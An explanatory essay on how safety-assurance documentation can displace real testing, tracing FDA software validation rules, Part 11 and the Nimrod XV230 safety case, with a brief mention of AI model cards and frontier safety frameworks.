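# How assurance paperwork displaces testing, from medical device software to frontier AI

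## What validation is and what it is meant to prove

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is fit for its intended use. It involves testing and analysing the system to find out whether it does what it should, and recording the findings so that another person can judge them. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants have worked this way for decades, mostly because the law requires it, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish similar documents. Displacement occurs when the effort of producing a record replaces the test or analysis the record is supposed to report. The best documented case is the software that factories use to make medical devices, but an independent review also found something similar in the safety work on a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and crashed in 2006.

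### Why a regulator asks for evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices from surgical gloves to implants, and it cannot test each one. Some tests use up the product. Under the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual its investigators follow, a laboratory needs 60 units to test a finished device for sterility, and none can be used afterwards. The agency would also learn little from a clean sample about a batch made next month with a new supplier or a changed machine setting.

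So the law makes the manufacturer responsible for the work. A firm has to run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for design, purchasing, production, complaints and so on, and the FDA checks whether that system gives reasonable assurance that the devices will be safe and effective. For the riskiest devices, the agency also reviews evidence about the design before sale. But much of what it knows about a factory's daily work comes from evidence the factory produced.

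Validation is one of the duties within the system. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines software validation as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that the specifications fit users' needs and intended uses, and that the software can consistently meet its requirements. Objective evidence means records or data that show a requirement was met and that another person can check. A table of inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs qualifies, but a programmer's belief that the code works does not.

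The FDA distinguishes validation from verification, though many software engineers use the words interchangeably. Verification means checking that the output of each development stage meets the requirements set for that stage. Validation means showing that software built to those requirements does what people need it to do. Neither can provide certainty. A developer "cannot test forever", as the FDA put it, and has no obvious point at which to stop, so the aim is a level of confidence that rises with the harm a failure could cause.

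A firm validates software for a particular use, so the same program can need much more evidence for one use than for another. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which ties validation effort to risk, gives the example of an off-the-shelf spreadsheet program in a factory that cures its products. If staff only type in time and temperature readings, it may be enough to assess the vendor and install the program properly. If someone writes a custom formula to compute statistics for monitoring the cure, the firm may have to validate that formula itself.

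The FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7%, to software failures. In 192 of the 242, a change made after the software's first release introduced the defect. A firm that validates its software only once, before release, and files the result therefore does not check the later changes, which introduced most of these defects.

The duty to validate covers both software inside a device and software used to make one. An infusion pump's dosing program is inside the device and can harm the patient directly if it fails. Manufacturers use production and quality system software to run machines, print labels, accept or reject components and track complaints. If this software fails, it can harm patients through a bad product or a wrong label, though a later check may catch the mistake first. The duty generally doesn't cover email and accounting programs.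 The long argument over validation paperwork has centred on production and quality system software. Firms often buy this software ready-made, so they have to show that somebody else's product works in their own plant.

### What an inspector sees

In an inspection, FDA investigators visit a firm to judge whether it meets these duties. At a public town hall, the FDA (2026) explained that investigators read quality data and documents, but also tour the site, ask how products and processes work, interview staff and watch processes in action. One official said that a firm cannot "just do a check box" for staff training, and that for riskier work it may need to show skill assessments or practical demonstrations.

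Even so, inspections depend heavily on records. Investigators choose which ones to read based on the product's risk and their own experience, without a statistical sampling plan. Under the FDA manual, physical samples "should not be routinely collected" to support a case about a firm's quality system, and the agency generally doesn't need them to send a warning letter. Investigators also must not record observations about whether a design is adequate, safe or effective. They can only assess the firm's design procedures and controls, and whether staff followed them. This is reasonable, because the agency has specialist reviewers for safety and effectiveness, and an investigator on a short visit is poorly placed to overrule them. But as a result, inspections often focus on whether the firm had an adequate procedure and can show that it followed it. Under the device regulation in force from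 1997 until February 2026, "establish" legally meant "define, document, and implement", so a firm that followed an excellent procedure without writing it down still broke the rule.

Form 483 is the list of objectionable conditions that an investigator gives a firm's management at the end of an inspection. The investigator goes through each item with senior managers. The FDA says the form is not a complete list of a firm's faults or a final finding that the firm broke the law. The agency considers the form alongside the inspection report, the evidence collected and any reply from the firm before deciding what to do.

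Firms fear the form because of what can follow. The FDA usually leaves minor deficiencies for the firm to correct, but serious ones usually lead to a warning letter. The agency can also withhold approval of a new device, hold a foreign firm's shipments at the border without examining them, seize products, or ask a court for an injunction. Device firms have 15 business days to submit their corrections and plans in writing. In draft guidance for drug makers, who face the same form, the FDA (2026) warned that it would not ordinarily delay a warning letter to read a reply that came in later than that. Firms can also be embarrassed publicly, because the FDA uses its page *Inspection Observations* to release data on what investigators cited, and it posts examples of recent forms.

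If a firm breaks the rules again after a warning, the FDA can send a letter requesting annual certificates from an outside consultant for up to two years, along with a statement from the chief executive that the firm has made the corrections. Agency staff may evaluate the technical merits of the consultant's report, or they may check only that the firm and the consultant have met the letter's terms. The FDA normally inspects the firm again afterwards.

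An investigator can spot a missing signature, or a requirement with no test, in minutes. Spotting a test that could never have failed is much harder, because the investigator has to understand how the software might break and work out whether the test would have caught it. The rules therefore give firms more incentive to fix visible gaps, and a cautious firm would probably spend on those first. This is an inference from the rules, and showing that firms behaved this way would require separate evidence.

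### The test, the record and the judgement

People use the word "validation" for three different things: a test, a record and a judgement. In the test, someone puts the software in a situation and watches what it does. The record is the document or data left behind. The judgement is the conclusion somebody draws, for instance that the firm may rely on the software to release products. A signed file tends to make all three look like a single achievement.

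A factory bonds parts with an adhesive that hardens in an oven. A batch passes if the oven's average temperature over an hour is between 118 and 122 °C. A logger takes twelve readings, one every five minutes, and a spreadsheet is meant to average them and display "accept" or "reject". The employee who wrote the formula mistakenly included only the first ten readings.

The firm validates the spreadsheet and produces a 60-page file containing a plan, numbered requirements, a table that links each requirement to a test step, and a script. The tester follows the script, typing 120 into all twelve cells and confirming that the average reads 120.0 and the verdict reads "accept". The tester attaches screenshots and signs every page, and a reviewer countersigns. Everything in the file is true, but the faulty formula still passes because ten 120s have the same average as twelve. A formula that returned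 the highest reading or copied the first cell would also pass.

Now suppose an engineer spends ten minutes on the spreadsheet instead, typing 120 into the first ten cells and 90 into the last two, as if the heater had died near the end of the cycle. The true average is (10 × 120 + 2 × 90) / 12 = 115, so the batch should fail. The spreadsheet shows 120.0 and "accept". The engineer corrects the formula, enters the same numbers again, gets 115.0 and "reject", and writes four lines giving the inputs, the expected result, and the results before and after the correction, with a name and a date. The record is short, but length is a poor guide to what a record contains, and this one is good objective evidence because a colleague can repeat the test. Records matter because they let others see what was tested. If the engineer had written only "checked, works", nobody could later have told this test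 from the one with the row of 120s.

Neither test shows whether the spreadsheet is fit to release batches. An oven that spent half the hour at 100 °C and half at 140 °C would average 120 °C and pass, though the adhesive might be ruined. The spreadsheet would pass verification because it calculates the average correctly, but it should fail validation because the average is not a sound basis for releasing the batch. Only someone who knows the adhesive can judge whether the average is enough, and more checks of the arithmetic would not help.

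### Safety cases, model cards and safety frameworks

Other fields have their own documents for the same purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It stresses that engineers should build the case from the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired.

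A model card, or system card, is a document that is released with an AI model and describes the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. The developer normally writes it, and runs or commissions most of the tests it describes.

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The developer typically defines levels of dangerous ability in advance and commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches them.

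These documents differ a good deal in form and legal standing, but their readers, much like an FDA investigator with a validation file, rely on an account of work they mostly did not see.

### Three questions to ask of any regime

The same three questions help show whether paperwork has displaced testing for an oven spreadsheet or an AI model. Could the test have produced a bad result? Would a bad result have changed a decision? Who did the firm write the record for?

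A pass is evidence against a fault only if the test was more likely to pass without the fault than with it. The strength of this evidence is the ratio P(pass | sound) / P(pass | faulty). With the row of 120s, the sound formula and the short one are both certain to pass, so the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds that the formula has this fault unchanged. With the two 90s at the end, the short formula cannot pass, so a pass rules it out. Sound software should pass nearly everything, so a test can be good even if the software passes it, as long as the fault would have made a pass less likely.

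An informative test can still have no effect on the decision to release a product. The engineer might try the two 90s after the batches have shipped, or a manager might blame the failure on a typing error and release them anyway. Whether a test could have changed the decision is usually the hardest thing for an outsider to establish, because it depends on what would have happened if the result had been different. Some evidence can help, such as a delayed release, a changed design, a pass mark fixed before the results came in, or a failure that staff recorded and dealt with. An unbroken run of passes is ambiguous, because the product may be excellent or the tests may be too easy.

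A colleague who will alter the formula next year wants the inputs, the expected values and any doubts the tester had. An inspector wants to find each requirement quickly, with a result and a signature against it. One record can serve both, and there is nothing dishonest in writing for an inspector. The trouble starts when people can be penalised for candour. Until February 2026, device firms' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews were exempt from FDA review. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) lets investigators read them, and the agency reasons that firms already have to give such reports to other regulators. Investigators can now see more of what a firm knows about its own weaknesses. But the firm's auditors now write for a reader who can issue a Form 483, and it is too early to tell whether this will make their reports blander.

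## How software validation became a set of documents, 1987 to 2003

The FDA has required device makers to validate production software since 1978, when it issued its first manufacturing rules for devices. The method most closely associated with that duty came from the agency's 1987 guidance on manufacturing processes such as sterilisation. Over the following years, both the FDA and the industry tried to apply the same terms to software.

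### Documented evidence

The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) described how drug and device makers could show that a manufacturing process works. Testing finished goods is often not enough to show this, because some tests are not sensitive enough and others miss variations that affect safety, so a firm has to study the process itself. The agency defined process validation as "establishing documented evidence which provides a high degree of assurance" that the process will consistently make a product that meets its specifications.

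This definition made the record part of validation. A firm that tested its steriliser thoroughly but kept no notes had not validated it. But the FDA also wanted demanding tests. Firms were to write a protocol that set the tests and pass marks in advance. They were then to run the process often enough to see how much the results varied, including under "worst case" conditions, those most likely to make it fail. If a machine failed, the firm had to find the cause, correct it and test again.

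The FDA said that its guideline was not a legal requirement and that no single approach would suit every case. Following it was still the safer choice, because a firm that did so could count on the agency accepting its methods. A firm that preferred other methods could discuss them with the FDA first, to avoid paying for work that the agency might later judge unacceptable.

The FDA rewrote its device rules in *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* (1996), effective June 1997. The three-sentence paragraph on production software, 21 CFR 820.70(i), required manufacturers that used computers in production or their quality systems to validate the software for its intended use under an established protocol. They also had to validate every software change before approving and issuing it, and document the validation activities and results. The paragraph did not mention risk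 or specify how much testing to do.

The same regulation required firms to validate a manufacturing process only if later inspection and testing could not fully verify the results. The software paragraph had no such exception. Commenters had asked the FDA to let firms verify off-the-shelf software instead of validating it. The agency refused, but it added the words "for its intended use", which tied the duty to what the firm used the software for. A firm that could not get the source code had to do black box testing, entering inputs and checking outputs without seeing how the program works.

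The FDA had some grounds for strictness. It cited a study of software-related device recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991, which attributed over 90% of the failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production. But the study concerned software that operates devices, so it is weak evidence about software used in factories.

### Electronic records

In 1991 drug makers asked the FDA how they could keep their required records without paper. The agency answered in 1997 with *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, usually called Part 11 after its place in the federal code. Firms could stay with paper, but those that chose electronic records had to validate the system, restrict access to it, and keep an audit trail (an automatic, time-stamped log of changes).

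The FDA reasoned that people who alter a paper record usually leave traces, while someone can change a database entry and destroy the original without any sign. A badly written query can also misrepresent accurate data. The agency set no numerical standard for validation, so that firms could decide what level suited their situation. One commenter warned that a binding rule would move the FDA from tools for communication ("technological quality") to tools for enforcement ("compliance quality"). The agency replied that it needed an enforceable baseline. To show why, it cited a comment arguing that supervisors should be able to replace their subordinates' signatures on records with their own.

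Under Part 11, a firm that kept required production records in a database also had to show that the database was accurate and reliable and could reveal invalid or altered records, even if the database never controlled a machine. Validation results were also required records, so a system that stored validation files could need its own validation file.

### The qualification sequence and GAMP

The rules left firms to work out the steps. In 1987 the FDA had described an installation qualification (IQ), which included testing equipment at its operating limits, and a performance qualification (PQ), which tested the whole process and, for devices, the product. In later practice, the operating tests became a separate stage between the two, called operational qualification (OQ).

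The drug industry's *Good Automated Manufacturing Practice* (GAMP) guide, whose third version appeared in 1998 and fourth in 2001, connected these tests to written specifications. Engineers usually draw the scheme as a V. The specifications run down the left side, from what the factory needs to how the system will provide it. The tests run up the right side, each checking the system against the specification opposite. The table shows how this might work for a computer-controlled oven that cures the adhesive in the earlier example.

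| Step | What the firm does | What it files |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides what to validate, who will do it and how | Validation plan |
| User requirements | States what the factory needs, such as an hour at 118 to 122 °C | User requirements specification |
| Functions | Describes what the oven must do, such as sound an alarm below 118 °C | Functional specification |
| Design | Sets out the sensors, software version and settings | Design specification |
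| Installation qualification | Checks the installed parts, version and settings against the design | Protocol and report |
| Operational qualification | Tests each function, including at its limits and with a failed sensor | Protocol and report |
| Performance qualification | Cures real parts repeatedly, with the usual staff and procedures | Protocol and report |
| Release | Links each requirement to a test and decides whether the oven is fit for use | Traceability matrix and summary report |

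A firm that keeps all of these separate ends up with twelve documents. Each test can find a problem the others would miss. Installation qualification can show that the supplier delivered the wrong software version, and operational qualification can show that the alarm never sounds. Performance qualification can show that an oven that heats well when empty is too cool when full of cold parts. Twelve documents may be reasonable for a custom-built oven that makes parts for an implant.

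These documents would be excessive for a simple instrument, and GAMP did not require them for every system. It sorted software into categories, with more work required for less standard software. Category 3 covered packages used largely as supplied, category 4 covered packages the firm configures, and category 5 covered custom code. McDowall (2021), in *Does CSA Mean "Complete Stupidity Assured?"*, describes using one fairly short document for category 3 and simple category 4 systems. It contains the requirements, the test cases, notes on any problems and the decision to release the system. McDowall, who has worked on validation for more than 35 years, used this approach even where the data were used in deciding whether to release a batch of medicine.

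### What the FDA wrote in 2002

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) began as a draft in 1997. The draft drew more than 650 questions, comments and recommendations from 36 organisations and individuals. Many wanted more detail on production and quality system software, so the agency added Section 6 to cover it. FDA guidance on Computer Software Assurance has since replaced that section.

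The agency supported its case for validation with the recall count described earlier, in which changes made after release caused most of the software recalls. Those changes introduced defects after the software's "initial production and distribution", which suggests that the count mainly covers software in devices. The count does not show how often faulty factory software led to a recall.

The FDA warned that, except for the simplest programs, nobody can test every input or every path through the code. A firm can test every function and every line and still have faulty software. If a test finds no errors, the agency wrote, "it may mean the testing was superficial". It also said that a good test case is likely to expose an error, that a successful test finds one, and that checking only the usual case is not enough. For production software, it told firms to test alarms, operator mistakes, startup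 and shutdown, and the highest and lowest permitted values. The row of 120s in the oven spreadsheet would have fallen well short of this, even with screenshots attached.

Because of these limits, the FDA argued that testing alone usually cannot establish confidence in software, and that developers should also prevent errors through careful requirements, design reviews and code inspections. This is sound advice, but it was hard to apply to software that a manufacturer had bought, because the manufacturer often could not see the code and some vendors refused audits. The FDA told these manufacturers to do enough black box testing to show that the software met their needs, but added that for many applications this would not be enough. It suggested that some products might be unsuitable if a better alternative existed. A manufacturer that kept the product could do little about the hidden code,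 but it could always add documents. That may have encouraged paperwork, although the FDA never recommended documents as a substitute for analysis.

The guidance told firms to match their effort to the software's complexity and safety risk, which allowed them to do less when the risk was low. An automated milling machine might need very little testing if the firm fully checked its output against the specification before release. The controller for a sterilisation cycle might need extensive testing, as might equipment used for acceptance checks on circuit boards for life-support devices. A firm that used only some functions of a package generally had to validate only those. The agency said it had tried to find the "least burdensome" way to comply and invited readers to propose a better one.

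The FDA was less flexible about documentation. It said a manufacturer should have documented user requirements, a protocol, acceptance criteria, test cases with results, and a validation summary. Those documents could be brief for a low-risk system, but the agency did not offer a shorter list. It accepted that some tasks might be unnecessary for very low-risk software, but wanted the developer to consider each task and document which ones were appropriate.

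### The retreat on Part 11 in 2003

By early 2003 the FDA had published a compliance policy guide and several draft guidances on Part 11, its rule on electronic records and signatures. That year it announced that it was re-examining the rule. It withdrew the policy guide and the drafts in February, and in August it finished *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), which narrowed how it would enforce the rule during the re-examination.

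The FDA reported concerns that some interpretations of Part 11 would go against the rule's purpose by unnecessarily restricting electronic technology, raise compliance costs well beyond what the agency had expected when it drafted the rule, and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. The agency agreed that some broad interpretations could lead to unnecessary controls and costs.

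The FDA decided to treat fewer records as subject to Part 11. For those that remained, it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. It also said it would not enforce Part 11 against systems already running before 20 August 1997, if they met its other rules and the firm had documented evidence that they were fit for use. It kept enforcing the rules on access limits, staff training and electronic signatures. It advised firms to base validation on risk, and said that validation would not be important for a word processor used only to write procedures.

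Many people in the drug industry welcomed the change and expected a much lighter burden, according to the trade magazine PharmTech. Device makers gained less, because the FDA said they still had to comply with 820.70(i). A system that no longer needed validation under Part 11 might still need it because it was part of production. The FDA still lists the 2003 guidance as final.

### How one procedure came to cover everything

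McDowall gives an example of how proportionate rules could still lead to excessive paperwork. A laboratory uses a spectrometer only to measure how much light a sample absorbs at one or two wavelengths. The company's standard procedure still demands three separate specifications, a detailed risk assessment, and step-by-step test instructions with screenshots to prove that the tester carried out every step. McDowall blames procedures that treat all systems alike and a very conservative drug industry. This single practitioner's account from 2021 cannot show how common such procedures were in 2003. A joint FDA and industry team later heard similar complaints from device makers.

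Comments on the FDA's 1997 draft of the software guidance are better contemporary evidence that firms were nervous. *Medical Devices* (2002), the notice announcing the guidance, summarises them. Some commenters feared that investigators would apply the guidance too rigorously. A few asked for a compliance matrix so they would know exactly how to satisfy the agency. Drug makers wanted the FDA to adopt the IQ, OQ and PQ terms. Many readers took the statement that software "cannot be partially validated" to mean that they must repeat every test after every change. The FDA replied, "That is not what we meant," and rewrote the passage.

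The agency refused to supply a matrix and repeated that firms could choose other effective approaches. It declined to build the guidance around IQ, OQ and PQ, but said firms could keep using the terms. But in the same notice, it told software developers that investigators would expect to see a procedure for finding and resolving flawed requirements, and documented evidence that the firm had used it. The GHTF, a task force of regulators and device makers from several countries, took a similar position on process validation. It accepted that different methods could be equally good, but wanted records of all validation activities.

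The FDA's 2003 guidance also recommended basing the extent of validation on a "justified and documented risk assessment," so a firm that wanted to do less had to write down why. That is reasonable, since otherwise a firm could call any neglected system low-risk. But a cautious quality department might find it easier to run the full procedure than to write and defend a reason for skipping part of it.

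The rest of the explanation is inferred from incentives. As the previous section described, an investigator can spot a missing document much more easily than a weak test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design specification for a low-risk label printer takes two days to write and will never reveal a fault, but answering a citation for its absence would take 100 days of staff time. Writing the specification saves time on average if the chance of a citation is above 2%. A better test of the printer would also take two days, but if an investigator would notice the weakness of the existing test only once in a thousand inspections, the better test would save an average of only a tenth of a day in answering citations. A manager who thinks mainly about inspections could therefore approve the specification and reject the more useful test. A manager who also considers the consequences of wrong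 labels might choose differently.

A firm's procedures would then make the habit hard to break, because device makers had to write procedures and follow them. Once a company procedure called for three specifications, an employee who wrote only one had violated it, even though the FDA had never asked for three. The company could change the procedure, but someone would have to approve the change and justify it at the next inspection.

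Consultants and templates probably spread the most cautious reading. A template sold to many clients has to suit the riskiest system any of them owns. A consultant may lose a client over a bad inspection, but is unlikely to hear about the hours a shorter template would have saved. The FDA allowed firms to hire outsiders for validation and noted that contractors took part in the arguments over Part 11. Neither fact shows what the consultants advised, so this part of the explanation is the least certain.

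The FDA also made strict demands, so firms were not simply misreading a permissive regulator. Some had argued in their comments that they should be able to assume the vendor of a widely used product had validated it. The FDA answered that, in its experience, such assumptions "are not always well founded". Others wanted to check the software's output instead of validating the software, as the rules allowed for manufacturing processes. The agency thought very few cases would justify this. The firm with the milling machine could therefore do very little testing if it checked every part, but it still needed a protocol and a written record of the results.

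## The Nimrod safety case and explanations of paper safety

The claim that paperwork crowded out testing at device firms is partly inferred from incentives. The evidence about the RAF's Nimrod is more direct, because an independent reviewer, Charles Haddon-Cave, compared the finished safety case with the aircraft and worked out who had written, checked and signed the document. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that military safety cases had led to "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Paper safety means that safety documents are complete but do not show, or affect, whether the system is safe.

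### The fire

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet. Nimrod XV230 was the first to enter service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

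Enemy presence cut short the search of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry worked largely from photographs and recovered recording equipment. The review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, conclusively identifies a hot-air duct in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay as what lit the fuel. Haddon-Cave was less certain where the fuel came from, but thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leak from a coupling in the bay the next most likely. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

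Designers had created the hazard in three steps over about twenty years. Around 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air between the engines to start them. Around 1979 British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning pack that drew on the duct, so the duct was routinely in use throughout a flight, at temperatures of up to about 400 degrees. Around 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. During refuelling, fuel could escape through a blow-off valve on the No. 1 tank, just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals.

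On this account, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that no component failed. If so, checking each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Somebody had to ask what would happen if fuel from one system reached the heat of another, a question a safety case is supposed to prompt.

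### Who wrote the safety case, and who signed it

Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Regulations made such cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. The customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, managed the work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

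The compilers numbered each hazard and were supposed to work out how serious and how likely it was, and what kept it under control. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, fire from the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the sign-off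 took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader later said that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable".

Several entries in the file were simply false. The Military Aviation Authority lists the main ones:

- The compilers recorded that a fire detection and suppression system protected the bay. It had neither.
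- They recorded that the cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started. Aircrew could have corrected this, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took part in the work, and very few people there knew the safety case existed.
- They relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cool. The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition.
- They put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. The review counted 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006.

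They also missed the position of the blow-off valve, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from it during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

Errors like these compound. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an assessor believes each of three safeguards makes a fatal fire ten times less likely. Together they seem to make it a thousand times less likely, and if none of them works, the assessment is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A catastrophic hazard could come to look tolerable in this way without anybody deciding to ignore it.

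### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people compiling the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew, so they searched old design papers for support, which he likened to archaeology, and did little fresh analysis.

A long record without a catastrophic fire is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet flies 400,000 hours in 30 years with a true risk of one such fire per 400,000 hours, its chance of a clean record is e⁻¹, or about 37%. A fleet with no such hazard is certain to have a clean record, so the ratio used earlier for the oven spreadsheet is 1/0.37, or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the safe fleet. The Nimrod's record was even weaker evidence, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the RAF began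 using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s.

In November 2004, while work on the safety case was under way, the hot-air duct serving the air-conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a specialist who advised Britain's workplace safety regulator on the review, adds that nobody considered what the incident meant for the rest of the fleet or the safety case.

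Of the three questions set out at the start, the Nimrod safety case did worst on whether a bad result would have changed a decision. The analysis showed that two in five hazards were still open, including the one that probably killed the crew, but the organisations accepted the safety case anyway.

A simpler explanation, that the ministry was short of people and time, probably accounts for some of the careless work, but not for why the ministry paid for four years of documentation and then did not read it carefully. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year and a target for the logistics organisation to cut its output costs by 20%. Human Factors 101 counts more than 900 cost-saving initiatives at the logistics organisation. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures played a major part in the accident. Human Factors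 101 also notes that consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million, and that the first had diverted resources from managing safety, so the paperwork directly displaced safety work.

### Twelve faults and a new name

Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod safety case was unusual. As quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he said "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases had the following faults.

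| Fault | What Haddon-Cave meant |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Authors piled up repetitive detail, often to justify an invoice |
| Obscure language | Readers struggled to understand the text |
| Wood for the trees | Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones |
| Archaeology | For old aircraft, authors mostly dug out design papers from decades earlier |
| Routine outsourcing | Project teams paid consultants who might never have seen the aircraft |
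| Lack of operator input | Authors left out the crews and engineers who knew it best |
| Disproportion | Teams spent far more than the risk or modification warranted |
| Ignoring age | Authors described the aircraft as designed, without its wear |
| Compliance only | Authors followed a set format and gave the answer the customer wanted |
| Audits of process | Auditors checked the procedure and left the substance alone |
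| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Authors argued that the aircraft was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe |
| Not living documents | Staff put the finished case on a shelf |

The Nimrod safety case was an extreme example of the last fault because it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

Other industries had similar complaints. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 heard that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In nuclear power, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes problems its inspectors have met. Some operators made a decision first and added the safety justification afterwards. Others approved many documents one by one and assumed that the whole case must be sound. The guide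 also warns of a "good news culture", in which authors play down difficulties or defer them to a future action plan. The regulator doesn't say how often these problems occur. Its staff also knew the Nimrod findings when they wrote the list, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but bring them in-house. Each aircraft type would have one concise case, maintained throughout its life and backed by a single risk register. Front-line crews and engineers would have a major role. He wanted the cases to be "SHAPED": succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

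He also wanted a new name, "risk case", to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. Similarly, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, thought authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where more work was needed. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, as he said in *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. But the new name did not catch on, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses "safety case" and defines it as an argument that the system is safe.

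The other remedies also had limited success. In the same manual, the Military Aviation Authority reports that safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence with no coherent thread linking it to the claim of safety. Its audits found that people had a poor understanding of what a robust case should do. The authority commissioned research on the problem, which reported in October 2016, seven years after the review. The authority has since rewritten its rules to put the argument and the aircraft's actual use first.

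### Explanations

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, proposed a general explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997), before this work on the Nimrod began. An auditor cannot repeat everything an organisation does, and so checks its systems of control instead. The organisation then has to create procedures, measures and records that an outsider can inspect. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Staff may keep the records apart from the real work, which carries on much as before (decoupling), or they may change their work to suit the measures (colonisation).

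If Power is right, records will multiply most where quality is hard to observe directly, and a failure will often lead to demands for more auditing. His account fits the Nimrod safety case, which the aircraft's operators had never heard of. Power drew his evidence from financial auditing and from British public services such as medicine and universities. His book is mainly an interpretation of how auditing spread, and it doesn't measure how much audits improve or reduce safety or quality. The theory is also hard to refute, because organisations that ignore their audits and organisations that reorganise around them can both be taken as evidence for it.

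Kelly's explanation is closer to the engineering. His article *Are Safety Cases Working?* appeared in a safety engineers' newsletter in January 2008, between the crash and the review, and Haddon-Cave suggested that it should be compulsory reading. Kelly described seven traps, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises. One of them, the "apologetic" safety case, comes from starting too late. If the analysis begins after the design is final and turns up a serious problem, fixing it may require a redesign that nobody can afford, so the team looks for reasons why the problem is acceptable. Kelly's account therefore predicts that starting a safety case early will lead to design changes, while starting late will lead to excuses for the existing design. Work on the Nimrod safety case began more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

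Kelly thought the biggest trap was treating the document as the goal. Early ministry guidance encouraged this by defining a safety case as a "structured set of documentation", much like the FDA's 1987 definition of process validation. His other traps were glossing over awkward facts, copying a standard format, shelving the finished case, impressing readers with complicated diagrams, and having people who can write a case but nobody who can challenge it. Kelly was well placed to judge because he had helped develop one of the main diagram notations. But his three-page article relies on professional observation and does not measure how often engineers fall into these traps.

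In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in a system's safety but could not have revealed a problem. The row of 120s in the oven spreadsheet is a small example. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. If Rae and Alexander are right, confidence will grow with the amount of safety activity, even when that activity cannot distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one.

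Their evidence comes from historical cases, many of them accidents in which people had received false assurance. These cases show that the phenomenon exists, but not how common it is, because nobody investigates an uninformative analysis if the system never fails. The Nimrod case also only partly fits their idea. An assessor who trusted the false entries could hardly have seen the danger, but the open and unclassified hazards were a visible warning to anyone who read the reports.

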